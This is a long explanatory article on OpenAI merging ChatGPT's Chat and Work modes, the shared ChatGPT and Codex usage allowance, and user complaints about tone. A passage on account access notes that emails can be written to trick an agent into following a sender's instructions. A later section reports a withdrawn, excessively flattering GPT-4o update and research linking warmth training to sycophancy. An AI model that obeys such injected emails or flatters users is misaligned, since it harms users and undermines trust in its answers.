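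The firm measured 27 weekly windows from March onward, leaving out any in which it used less than 30% of the allowance. The $67 median covers only the period since August, and the median before that was $115. The last seven windows all fell between $61 and $81.

That drop may reflect a change of model rather than a cut in the allowance. In August the default model changed from GPT-5.5, which cost developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, to a Sol model that cost $2 and $10. If OpenAI sets the allowance by computing power, the same amount of work would have a lower price. FinOps LLM thinks this explanation is more likely, and it is probably right, but the measurement cannot rule out a cut.

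With an allowance worth $67 a week, a Plus subscriber could run the task in the credits example about 84 times with GPT-6 Sol, or about 17 times with Astra. This assumes that the allowance follows developer prices for every model, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

The recent median also comes from few windows, all from one firm's coding work, and office tasks in Work may use a different mix of tokens. The weekly figure of $67 is hard to reconcile with the $640 of Codex use on Plus that the article reports for August, which is more than nine weeks' worth. OpenAI's early resets that month could account for some of the difference, but the article does not explain it.

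FinOps LLM's Pro figures are even less reliable, because it did not test those plans. It multiplied $67 by 5 and by 20 to get about $335 a week for Pro 100 and $1,340 for Pro 200. The firm warns that this method may not work, because it found that Anthropic's $200 plan, sold as "20x", had a weekly limit only 1.5 to 2 times that of the $100 plan. The Pro 100 estimate also predates the October doubling.

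The article ends by inviting readers to book a free audit of their AI spending with FinOps LLM. The firm may gain clients if readers find AI costs confusing, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate or understate the $67 figure. Plus subscribers can check the figure by repeating the calculation from Codex's logs, which is better than relying on the firm's reputation.

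## The merged Chat and Work experience: announcement, test and rollout

OpenAI told users about the merger by email. TechCrunch reported it on 2 November under the headline "OpenAI is finally merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs". *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that users will be able to go "from exploring an idea to having ChatGPT carry it through". They can bring in their files and plugins, ask ChatGPT to make a website or presentation or do something on the web, and review and guide the work. Codex stays separate in the desktop app.

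Work could already do everything on that list, but users can now start the job in an ordinary conversation. The sales manager who wanted slides about a bad August could ask why sales fell, look at a chart, and then request the ten slides without changing tabs or explaining the job again.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将停用旧版ChatGPT Classic应用，合并聊天和工作标签页* (2026), which relays a 9to5Mac report, Greg Brockman had admitted a few months earlier that the new ChatGPT interface was rather confusing, and said OpenAI wanted to remove the Work tab by the end of the year and move its functions into regular ChatGPT. If he said this in July or August, the plan predates Anthropic's merger of chat and Cowork, announced on 16 September, and the charge that OpenAI copied Anthropic looks weaker.

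### The Pro test and the December date

The email said that a small group would try the merged experience first, within weeks. On 24 November, Thibault Sottiaux wrote on X that OpenAI had started giving it to a small number of Pro subscribers. OpenAI has not said how many, or whether they came from all three Pro tiers.

The December date in most of the coverage is for the shared allowance. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that Plus, Pro and Business plans will share one allowance across ChatGPT and Codex from December, "as we bring the agentic capabilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience". The quoted clause links the two changes but gives no separate date for the merged experience. Brockman's aim of removing the tab by the end of the year is the closest thing to a deadline for that.

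Reporters understandably treated the merged interface and the shared allowance as one change. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* described the Pro test as a trial of the shared allowance, while *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) described a new interface and a new meter arriving together. Both accounts may be right for the testers, but everyone else could get the changes at different times. A Plus subscriber, for example, might have a shared allowance for part of December while Chat and Work are still in separate tabs.

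As of 5 December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a wider release of the merged experience. Around 29 November, the Hindi news site Jagran reported that it was still in early testing with selected Pro users. Faisal's article of 30 November also described a limited rollout, and the help page that OpenAI updated on 1 December still listed Chat and Work as separate choices. Most subscribers therefore probably still had the toggle at the start of December.

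The plans for Free and Go users are even less clear. They have Work only in the desktop app, so a merged ChatGPT on the web and on phones would either give them an agent there for the first time or only remove the label from the Chat they already have. OpenAI has not said which, and it has given no date for Enterprise customers either.

### The end of ChatGPT Classic

OpenAI announced a third change at about the same time. ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app, will stop working on 30 January 2027. *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d’OpenAI* (Loupia, 2026) reports that people who open the app on Mac or PC now see a banner with this notice. OpenAI tells them to move to the new app and promises that their whole chat history will be there, so they can continue unfinished conversations.

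OpenAI promised in July to keep Classic updated. But by November, Classic had not received a new model in a while, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that Classic had become less reliable because OpenAI's newer models increasingly depended on features only the new app had, such as the choice of reasoning level.

The retirement of ChatGPT Classic does not depend on the merger, though Europa Press' *OpenAI retirará ChatGPT Classic en enero* (2026) and other reports covered them together. The two changes affect some of the same people. Many who kept Classic did so to avoid the July redesign, with its hidden chats and confusing modes. If OpenAI finishes the merger by late January, they will move directly from a chat-only app to one where any conversation may turn into a task, without having to learn the separate Chat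 and Work tabs. Mac users who object to Electron will have to accept it or use ChatGPT in a browser.

### How a message becomes a task

OpenAI's public description leaves out the most important detail, which is what makes ChatGPT start a task instead of just answering a message. Testers do not seem to have published accounts detailed enough to settle this. The email's wording, in which users "ask ChatGPT to build a website", suggests that the request itself is enough to start a task. Anthropic's merged Claude works that way.

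A question about the capital of Peru clearly doesn't need an agent, but a request like "Make something to split the costs of our ski trip" is ambiguous. Since October, Chat has been able to put a working bill splitter directly in its answer, using a feature called Intelligent UI. Work could instead build a Site, which the user could publish and send to the whole group. Before the merger, users chose between the two by selecting a tab. In the merged experience, ChatGPT has to guess which one the user wants or ask. If it guesses wrong, the user gets either a widget that their friends can't open or a web app that nobody needed.

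OpenAI recently ended most automatic switching from Instant, ChatGPT's fast setting, to longer reasoning on Plus and Pro. It would be odd if the company now let Instant start a long agent task without asking.

The rules for the shared allowance support the same conclusion. Instant conversations will not count toward it, and an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that subscribers can keep using Instant after the allowance runs out, Sunil reports. If Instant could launch full agent tasks, subscribers could run expensive tasks without using their allowance. So the most likely design is that Instant mostly answers questions, while the higher settings can also carry out tasks. This is an inference, and OpenAI could instead charge for any task that begins in an Instant conversation.

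### Which model does the work

Chat and Work have had separate model menus, which are hard to combine in a single conversation. Plus subscribers, for example, could use GPT-6 Astra in Work but not in Chat. If they ask Astra for a presentation in the merged experience and then ask a simple question about one slide, OpenAI has to either let Astra answer, which gives Plus subscribers a use of Astra previously reserved for Pro, or switch models mid-conversation. GPT-6.2 may make this easier because, according to one of OpenAI's two accounts, it is reaching both Chat and Work.

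Users will probably keep some choice of model, since OpenAI says that the amount of allowance a request uses will depend partly on "the model you choose". Those who don't choose will get OpenAI's default, which the company sometimes changes. In October, some Plus and Pro users found that GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium had replaced GPT-6.1 Sol at Light in Work's presets. In a merged ChatGPT, a change like that could affect ordinary questions as well as tasks.

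### Following and stopping a task

The email says users can review and guide the work but doesn't explain how. Two features of the Chat tab may preview this. When GPT-6 Pro divides a task among several agents there, users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open each completed task to see what each agent did. GPT-6 in Chat can also begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds without another prompt. Both features let a long job run inside a conversation, without a project-management interface.

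Work already has the other controls a merged mode would need, such as the ability to change a task partway through and requests for approval. OpenAI has not listed which controls will carry over, but it would have little reason to drop these, and its promise that users can guide the work would mean little without them.

On the web and on phones, the merged experience will probably run tasks in the cloud, as Work does. The email's examples (a website, a presentation, a job on the web) can all run there. At the July launch, OpenAI described users starting a task on a phone, reviewing a draft while out, checking on a longer job between meetings, and continuing it on the web at their desks. The desktop app should remain the only place where ChatGPT can use files and programs on the user's own computer, because that limit depends on where the agent runs, not on the tabs.

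The merger's effect on voice calls is harder to predict. Since September, people have been able to use plugins by voice in Chat, but only a voice call in Work could produce documents or operate a browser. An unfinished task can continue in text after the user hangs up. A merged ChatGPT could offer this in every call, so that someone who calls to talk through a trip ends up with a finished itinerary, but OpenAI has not said it will.

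### The case for one mode

With one mode, people no longer have to guess the size of a job before they begin, or start again in another tab when they guess wrong. The sales manager's questions about August are in the same conversation as her request for slides, so they become part of the instructions. She doesn't have to repeat that she thinks the July discount pulled sales forward, or that she doesn't want to blame the warehouse.

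The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes an internal memo, seen by Wired, in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". The restructuring behind the memo put ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for outside developers in one product organization. The November merger only partly carries out that plan, because programmers still get their own view. Keeping that view seems sensible, since few people open Codex by accident and a developer reviewing changes to a repository needs a different screen from someone planning a dinner.

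One mode also saves OpenAI from explaining the difference between two, which it had failed to do clearly since July.

### The case for two

Users could tell from the tab roughly how much of their allowance they were about to use. Usage varied between Work tasks, and The Decoder noted at the launch that it came out of a pool Work shared with Codex, ChatGPT for Excel and Workspace Agents. Anyone who stayed in Chat could ignore this. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) likewise notes that in the months before December, people could use Work and Codex without worrying about their regular ChatGPT allowance.

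Keeping two modes is also more predictable. A person who types a question into Chat expects a reply in seconds or minutes. If ChatGPT treats "Can you compare these three laptops?" as a research project, the user may wait far longer for a polished report when a short paragraph would have been enough. Giving a quick reply to a request that needed research is a smaller problem, since the user can ask for more.

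The July redesign showed how much people mind when an agent gets in the way of a conversation. In *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again*, Siegler wrote that the strangest thing about the new app was that OpenAI had "completely buried the actual chat functionality" in a product still named ChatGPT. The November plan avoids burying chat by bringing Work's abilities into the conversation, but the agent could still get in the way, less obviously, if ordinary questions keep setting off tasks.

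On balance, the single mode looks better for most people, provided they can easily get a plain answer when they want one. Instant may serve that purpose, but users then still have to choose, before they type, between a fast setting that doesn't use up their allowance and slower ones that do. This is better than the old choice because they can change the setting without leaving the conversation, but it means "no more choosing" somewhat oversells the merger. Someone who wants long reasoning without an agent, say for a difficult proof or a legal question, may have no setting that guarantees it.

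### Access to files and accounts

The merged ChatGPT puts an agent that can act on a user's accounts in the same place where people ask everyday questions. Chat could already read connected services such as Slack, so the new risk comes mainly from the actions ChatGPT might take in them. In the old design, opening the Work tab was a small sign that the user wanted ChatGPT to act. Without the tab, ChatGPT has to rely on permission requests alone to confirm this.

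OpenAI described the most relevant controls on 25 August, when it let Work's cloud browser complete tasks on some websites that require a login. When the agent reaches such a site, ChatGPT shows the login screen. The user enters their credentials, by hand or with a password manager, and any security code, and the agent then continues the task. OpenAI says the model never sees the username or password, and that ChatGPT does not store them or use them for training.

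These measures protect the password, but the site may keep the user signed in for later tasks. An agent in a signed-in account can place an order or send a message without the password. Users can limit this by deleting the browser's data for one site or all sites under Cloud browser in ChatGPT's settings, though few are likely to do so after every task.

The pause for approval matters more, particularly when Work runs unattended. Since August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to have Work start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, a Slack channel gets a message, or someone changes a pull request (a proposed edit to a software project) on GitHub. Anyone can send an email, including one written to trick an agent into following the sender's instructions. OpenAI says actions that require approval wait until the user has reviewed them. How much this protects users depends on which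 actions require approval and whether users read the requests before approving them.

Administrators of managed workspaces can switch Work off for some or all staff. Once Work is no longer a separate mode, OpenAI will need to give them another way to allow chat while blocking the agent. It has not yet described one.

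## Complaints that ChatGPT is losing its personality

By early December, there was little public evidence that merging the chatbot with an office agent had changed how the chatbot sounded, or that many people had complained about such a change. The November objections that reached the press were mostly about usage limits.

Two news sites quoted the same post on X, whose writer told OpenAI that the merger was "the worst thing you can do right now" and would kill the only feature that made a subscription worth having. Sunil presents the post as a reply to Thibault Sottiaux's announcement of the Pro test. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback* presents it as one of many complaints made before the test began. The post doesn't suggest that the writer had tried the merged experience. Both sites took it as a complaint about usage, but the writer never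 mentions tone or names the feature, and might have meant Chat itself.

Sottiaux said the Pro test was meant to collect feedback before a wider release. Eleven days later, no tester appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's tone before and after the merger, and OpenAI staff do not appear to have addressed the subject. The worry that ChatGPT is losing its personality is based mainly on a few older complaints and on what happened when OpenAI withdrew a popular model in 2025.

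### What users said before the merger

The closest thing to a protest against the merger's direction came in July, after the desktop redesign. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Time to say goodbye*, Manfred_Warmuth wrote that the new Mac app felt like "ChatGPT without the Chat" and added, "Sometimes I don't want an agent." The user had worked with ChatGPT professionally for years, returning to the same conversations after days or weeks, and now felt that OpenAI expected everything to become a task for an agent.

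This user had at least tried the product, but complained about losing conversation as a way of working and said little about ChatGPT's wording. Avinash, who replied for OpenAI, agreed that projects, agents and tasks should expand what ChatGPT can do, and passed the post to the product team. When projects returned to the app, Manfred_Warmuth welcomed them and asked for a permanent list of chats, a request Avinash also passed on.

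Another forum post from July, *Make Chat a First-Class Mode Alongside Work and Codex*, asked for three equal modes, almost the opposite of the November plan, because studying a paper or thinking through a decision doesn't end in a deliverable. The merger removes the separate Chat mode, but it could still satisfy the post's writer if ChatGPT converses by default and starts a task only when someone wants one.

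Complaints about tone are also older than the merger, and they contradict one another. In March, a columnist for Security Boulevard (2026) described moving to Claude for writing that needed a particular voice, and quoted a commenter who found that the once witty and warm ChatGPT now read like "a bland corporate memo". In August, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of Reddit posts from people who found ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini too wordy and theatrical, some of whom had gone back to older models. In September, other users accused ChatGPT of flattering everyone, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported five tests and reached a different conclusion.

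The users who found ChatGPT too bland, too poetic or too flattering had different tastes, and were probably using different models and settings. The AI Downside exists to document what is wrong with AI, so its selection is weak evidence of how common the complaint was. Any complaints about the merged experience will need the same caution, because some people were already unhappy with ChatGPT's tone before the merger.

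### How the merger could change the tone

A change of model is the best-documented possible cause. At the end of October, Work and Codex still had models that Chat lacked. OpenAI said on its help page that regular conversations could not use GPT-6.1 Sol, and it told Enterprise and education customers the same about GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI, 2026).

Two models can sound quite different when given the same question and instructions. If the merged experience sends ordinary questions to a model previously used only in Work, users may notice the difference. OpenAI has documented the separate menus but has not said which models the testers are using, or that the models in Work are colder.

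Training is a more speculative cause. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing a task correctly, which does not reward kindness to the user. OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as an improvement in agentic coding, computer use and professional work, and did not mention conversation. It has not said that this training affects tone. If it does, Chat users may have experienced some of the effect well before the merger, because GPT-6 Sol arrived in Work and Codex on 22 September and in Chat two weeks later.

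The tone could also change without a new model if OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The sample replies on OpenAI's help page for its personality settings show how large the difference can be. When someone asks whether they are overthinking an hour without an answer to a message, the Friendly personality begins, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", while the Efficient one replies, "You are assuming intent from silence."

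Codex's command-line tool has a personality setting. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Personality System*, explains that the tool combines the model's base instructions with the chosen personality, then adds any instruction files from the user's project. An instruction in one of those files to be brief and not explain itself can make Codex terse, whatever personality the user picked. OpenAI built Work with Codex technology, so Work may combine instructions in a similar way. The merged experience may also inherit Work's instructions instead of Chat's. Both of these points are guesses.

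### Settings and memory

Users who dislike the result will presumably try the tone controls first. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes settings that turn warmth, enthusiasm, and the use of headings, lists and emojis up or down. OpenAI says these affect ChatGPT's style but not its abilities. Users can also write custom instructions, which can be up to 5,000 characters long on Plus and higher plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these apply immediately to all chats.

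That page doesn't mention Work, but Work may be able to use custom instructions. OpenAI says elsewhere that when someone shares a scheduled Work task, the recipient's copy leaves out the sender's custom instructions and saved memories. It would have little reason to say this if Work always ignored them. OpenAI has not said how closely the merged experience will follow custom instructions during a long task.

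A more important documented limit of the personality setting is that it governs how ChatGPT talks to the user, but not necessarily what it writes for them, such as emails, résumés or code. ChatGPT matches the tone of those to the request and the context.

Suppose someone types, "I need to tell my brother I can't come to his wedding." In Chat, with the Friendly personality, ChatGPT might ask what happened and talk through how the brother is likely to take it. A merged ChatGPT could treat the message as a task and return a finished letter. Even if the letter were good and the model and settings were unchanged, the user would have lost the conversation they wanted. Of the ways the merger could make ChatGPT seem colder, this looks the most likely, because it requires only that ChatGPT misjudge what someone is asking for. This is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT decides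 when to start a task.

Memory could have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional responses, can weaken or override the selected personality. Someone who asks for formal language in every quarterly report might find ChatGPT more formal when they want to talk about their divorce. The merger would make this more likely if it leads people to do more office work in the same ChatGPT they confide in.

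Private conversations could also leak into tasks. Loupia (2026) reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* that OpenAI addressed this in the October revision of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant, ChatGPT should not reveal a pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. Under the revision, models should also understand the purpose of an instruction before applying it. This would help with the wedding message too, if the models follow it well.

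### The GPT-4o protest of August 2025

Users reacted strongly to an earlier change in ChatGPT's personality. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the previous favorite, from the menu. Users said GPT-5 felt colder and less creative, and some called GPT-4o their "AI soulmate", according to the newsletter writer Jonas. The next day, Sam Altman promised to let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o.

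OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users, and soon afterwards adjusted GPT-5 to sound warmer. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* suggested that free users try the personalization settings. Its writer found that adding "Be talkative and conversational" to the custom instructions helped a lot.

After a reprieve of about six months, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

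Research on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, suggests that such protests can reflect real distress. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study which found that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Most people don't use ChatGPT as a companion, but the users who called GPT-4o a soulmate evidently came close to doing so.

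The merger resembles the GPT-4o case in that OpenAI simplified a menu and so took away something that some users had deliberately chosen. In 2025, OpenAI probably underestimated how many people had a reason for their choice.

The differences are larger. The 2025 protesters had used GPT-5 and could compare its replies with GPT-4o's, while almost nobody outside OpenAI has used the merged ChatGPT. They also wanted a particular model back, so OpenAI could satisfy them by restoring it to the menu. If the merged ChatGPT turns out colder, the cause might be a model, a set of instructions or its readiness to start tasks, and restoring the Chat tab would fix only some of these. But OpenAI gave much more warning this time. It announced the merger weeks before the first test and began with a small group, so it has a chance to correct the tone before most users encounter it.

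### The case for a plainer assistant

Altman has agreed with a user who called humanity ChatGPT's "most distinguishing characteristic", and TechRadar concluded that personality keeps people coming back more than capability does. But a pleasant personality can make an assistant worse at its job. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Fortune pointed out that the update conflicted with OpenAI's own Model Spec, which says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

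In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested whether warmth, which is less extreme than flattery, is also harmful. They further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

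The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, so a model that had got 20 questions in 100 wrong would get about 27 wrong. The gap grew to nearly 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness, which is when people might most want warmth. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief.

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained models to sound colder. The colder models showed no comparable loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth itself caused the errors.

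The result supports a plainer ChatGPT for some purposes. The sales manager who thinks the July discount caused the bad August needs to be told if the figures don't support that, and a model trained to be agreeable might not tell her. But the study does not show that making a model colder makes it reliably more accurate, so a curt ChatGPT could be unpleasant without being more accurate. The researchers also tested older models and changed them by retraining, so turning up the warmth in ChatGPT's settings may have a smaller effect or none.

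One person may want both warm and blunt replies from a merged ChatGPT on the same day, but OpenAI's tone settings apply across all chats. Someone who turns up the warmth for personal conversations also gets it when checking a budget. *2 feature requests i would like to see*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, proposes separate layers of personalization for the whole account, each project and each chat. The sales manager could then get blunt replies about the August figures and kinder ones about everything else.

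## The shared ChatGPT and Codex allowance and its arithmetic

OpenAI announced the shared allowance on a short help page, which users noticed around 30 October. By 1 November, *OpenAI legt die Nutzungslimits von ChatGPT und Codex zusammen* (Dobler, 2026) had told German readers what their teams should check.

From December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will draw on one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI will measure use in tokens, and more advanced models and complex tasks will generally use more. Instant chat doesn't count toward the allowance. The Usage page in ChatGPT's settings will show how much of the allowance is left and when it resets. Subscribers who run out can wait for the reset, upgrade their plan, or buy credits to continue using "eligible features".

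Codex will stay separate from ChatGPT in the interface, but the two will share one usage allowance. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit* that someone who runs Codex through a long evening will have less left the next morning for research in ChatGPT.

Work and Codex already shared an allowance with Workspace Agents and ChatGPT for Excel, and OpenAI says PowerPoint can also share it on Plus and Pro. The December change adds Chat's reasoning models to that allowance.

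### No date and no sizes

On 3 November, 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPTとCodexの利用枠を12月から統合。Plus・Pro・Businessが対象* (2026) noted that OpenAI's help page gave no exact date for the switch, no token limits for the plans and no credit prices. When Cornelißen read the page on 26 November, it still gave no exact date, and OpenAI had not said how large the allowance would be on any plan. As of 5 December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the date or the size of the allowance.

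A single allowance may already apply on all three plans, as TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported on 1 December. But the article covers this together with a correction to how OpenAI counts GPT-6.2 usage, and either change could make an allowance run out faster.

*ChatGPT legt Chat und Work zusammen* (Vogt, 2026) reports that on 2 November the Usage page still carried a notice that conversations in Chat did not count. Subscribers who no longer see that notice probably have the shared allowance.

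### Free, Go and Enterprise

The rule doesn't mention Free, Go or Enterprise. OpenAI has announced no change to Free and Go, where text chat is unlimited and Codex has its own limits. A Go subscriber who uses up the month's Codex allowance should still be able to use the Think button, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* describes as a way to give the model more time on harder questions.

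Enterprise customers already had something like a shared budget. In August, Tbreak's *ChatGPT Plus usage limit 5 hour cap returns* described Enterprise and education accounts as using a separate credit system. Organizations that pay this way can spend the same credits on Chat messages and Codex tasks.

The exemption for Instant also has a precedent from the GPT-5 period. A user's forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex vs GPT-5.2*, quoted OpenAI's price list for Business and Enterprise, which gave GPT-5.2 Instant as unlimited.

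### What a question might cost

OpenAI says it will measure use in tokens, but more advanced models use more of the allowance, so each token must have a weight that depends on the model. OpenAI hasn't published these weights.

Its credit prices for Business and Enterprise offer a rough guide, if the weights follow the same proportions. In November, GPT-6 Sol cost 50 credits per million tokens of new input, 5 per million of cached input and 250 per million of output. The token counts below are invented, and they treat the model's reasoning as output:

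| Request to GPT-6 Sol | New input | Cached input | Output | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short question | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 1.05 |
| The same question about a long document | 101,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 6.05 |
| A follow-up question about that document | 1,000 | 105,000 | 4,000 | 1.6 |
| A Work task | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20 |

All three questions would cost less than the flat 10 credits that OpenAI charges organizations for a GPT-6 reasoning message in Chat. Counting tokens therefore benefits people who ask short questions. It is worse for people who upload long reports and ask for a thorough analysis at Extra High, which could produce far more than 4,000 tokens.

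The Work task uses as many credits as 19 short questions, so for many people who use both, the agent will probably use most of the allowance. FinOps LLM estimated that a week of Codex on Plus was worth $67, or about 1,675 credits at 4 cents each. Twenty short reasoning questions a day would use 147 credits a week, or about 9% of that. That percentage is very rough, because FinOps LLM measured only coding, and did so before GPT-6.2.

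At 1.05 credits per message, the old Chat limit of 3,000 messages a week, which Zenken reported for Plus in March, would use 3,150 credits, nearly twice the estimated allowance. Most subscribers, though, never used the messages they would lose.

The choice of model could affect usage of the allowance more than the number of questions does. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, so the same 20 questions a day would use about 44% of the allowance with Astra. If the merged experience lets Plus subscribers use Astra for ordinary questions, they will have to check which model is selected.

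### From two caps to one

Let w be the amount a subscriber uses on Work and Codex in a week, and c the amount the same person uses on reasoning models in Chat, measured in the same unit. Call the old Work and Codex budget B and the old Chat limit K. (OpenAI seems to have counted K in messages, so converting it to the same unit is an approximation.) Before the change, each kind of use had its own cap:

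w ≤ B and c ≤ K

With the shared allowance, whose size is A, only the total matters:

w + c ≤ A

If someone used the whole Work and Codex budget every week (w = B), her total is now B + c. She loses nothing only if the new allowance, A, is at least B + c. If OpenAI keeps the budget at its old size and starts counting Chat, she has to cut her total use by c.

Someone who left an amount s of the budget unused each week needs a smaller increase, because his total is B − s + c and A has to be at least that. If s is larger than c, he could keep his habits even if OpenAI added nothing.

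To guarantee that nobody lost anything, OpenAI would have to make the shared allowance, A, at least B + K, the sum of the old caps. It hasn't promised this, and says only that it expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. Keverenge is more optimistic and says most users will hit their limits less often than they do today.

OpenAI's forecast could be correct even if the allowance doesn't grow, because many subscribers probably leave much of their Work and Codex budget unused. So we can't infer much from the forecast about the size of A, or about what will happen to people who were already close to a limit.

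### Three invented subscribers

Suppose the old weekly budget for Work and Codex was 100 units and the old Chat limit was worth 150. These numbers and the three people below are invented. Ruth uses only Instant. Karl asks reasoning models hard questions all day and rarely gives an agent a task. Dana programs with Codex until her budget runs out, and asks a reasoning model for advice while she works.

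| | Work and Codex (w) | Reasoning in Chat (c) | Total | If A is 100 | If A is 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Karl | 5 | 105 | 110 | 10 short | 5 to spare |
| Dana | 100 | 20 | 120 | 20 short | 5 short |

Under the old rules, all three stayed within their limits. With a shared allowance of 100 units, Karl and Dana both run out. An increase of 15 units is enough for Karl, who left 95 units of his Work and Codex budget unused. Dana used all of hers, so she needs an increase of 20, which equals her c.

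If Dana spreads her use evenly over the week, an allowance of 100 runs out about 28 hours before it resets. She can no longer switch to a reasoning model in Chat when Codex stops, so unless she pays for more, she has only Instant until the reset.

A programmer who always used up the Codex allowance and never used reasoning models in Chat would benefit from any increase OpenAI made to the shared allowance to cover other people's chats. Karl could also benefit if A were larger than 150, because he could then ask more questions than the old Chat limit allowed.

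### The five-hour limit

TechRadar still described a five-hour allowance on Plus in December, which suggests that OpenAI has kept that limit alongside the weekly one. If so, w + c has to stay within the five-hour limit in each window as well as the weekly limit, and a user could run out partway through the day with weekly allowance left.

Suppose Dana's five-hour limit is 20 units and she uses 19 on Codex. She then has one unit left for reasoning questions until the window ends, even if most of her weekly allowance is unused. Before the change, her Codex session would not have affected those questions. Pro subscribers have avoided this problem so far because their plans have only the weekly limit.

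### The GPT-6.2 correction

The effect of the shared allowance will be hard to measure by comparing November with December, because OpenAI also changed how it counts GPT-6.2 usage. Thibault Sottiaux admitted on 26 November that OpenAI had undercounted most users' use of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol since launch. Cornelißen reports that, after the correction, people reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than the week before. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, also gives 40% as the upper figure.

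If "40% faster" means that the same work now uses 1.4 times as much of an allowance, the allowance covers about 71% of the Astra work it covered a week earlier. For Sol, the figure is 80%. The correction raises w, and also c for anyone using GPT-6.2 in Chat, but it doesn't change A. A Plus subscriber whose allowance seems to have shrunk may be seeing the effect of the correction, the shared allowance or both.

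### What counts as Instant

For people like Ruth, the exemption for Instant is the most important part of the rule. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布额度新规* (2026), OpenAI's notice told users their current plan included unlimited use of Instant. Cornelißen adds that Instant will keep working after the allowance runs out. OpenAI may still restrict use in extreme cases, since it says any unlimited access on Pro is subject to guardrails against abuse.

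It is less clear which models the exemption covers. On 2 November, Vogt found GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 Sol under "Sofort", the name for Instant in the German version of ChatGPT. Neither the email nor the app indicated whether both models were exempt. The obvious reading is that any model run at the Instant setting is exempt, but OpenAI could have meant only the default model.

If ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when Business customers have Instant selected, they could have to pay even though they chose the free setting.

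The rule is somewhat ambiguous because it exempts "Instant chat" but doesn't mention tasks that begin in an Instant conversation. Vogt gives the example of someone who asks for a presentation in the merged experience, which starts an agent. He writes that it becomes clear only afterwards whether this counts toward the allowance.

OpenAI has promised to show how much of the allowance is left, but not how much of it a request will use. An exact figure would be difficult to give in advance, because the number of steps in an agent's task isn't known at the start. It should be much easier to show whether a request will count at all. A small label beside the message box would be enough, and would replace the information that users used to get from the Work tab.

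Until then, users can measure how much of the allowance a typical task uses by noting the percentage left on the Usage page before and after it. This works better for large tasks than for single questions, which may be too small to change the percentage. Cornelißen recommends watching how quickly the allowance shrinks over the first few days before buying credits or changing plans.

It is also unclear whether the shared allowance will cover Pro messages in Chat. OpenAI has counted the Pro messages included with Business separately from usage in Work and Codex, and the new rule doesn't mention them. If OpenAI keeps these limits, subscribers will still have more than one budget to track. If it moves Pro messages into the shared allowance, a Standard user could send more than the current 15 a month, but each one might use a large part of the week's tokens.

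### When the allowance runs out

A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset at no charge. The five-hour limit may reset the same afternoon, but someone who uses up the week's allowance on the second day has to wait five days. Upgrading from Plus to Pro 100 costs another $80 a month and brings a larger allowance. When OpenAI doubled the Pro allowances in October, it warned that a larger allowance does not guarantee a proportional increase in finished tasks, because the amount of work still depends on the model, task and settings.

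Credits might not help everyone. OpenAI says they can pay for supported features including Codex, Work, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, depending on the plan, but it doesn't name reasoning models in Chat. That made little difference while Chat had its own limit. Under the shared allowance, a Plus subscriber who uses it all on Codex may want to buy a few more reasoning questions, and OpenAI hasn't said whether those are an "eligible feature". Excluding them would be strange, since the merged experience is supposed to remove the distinction between a question and a task.

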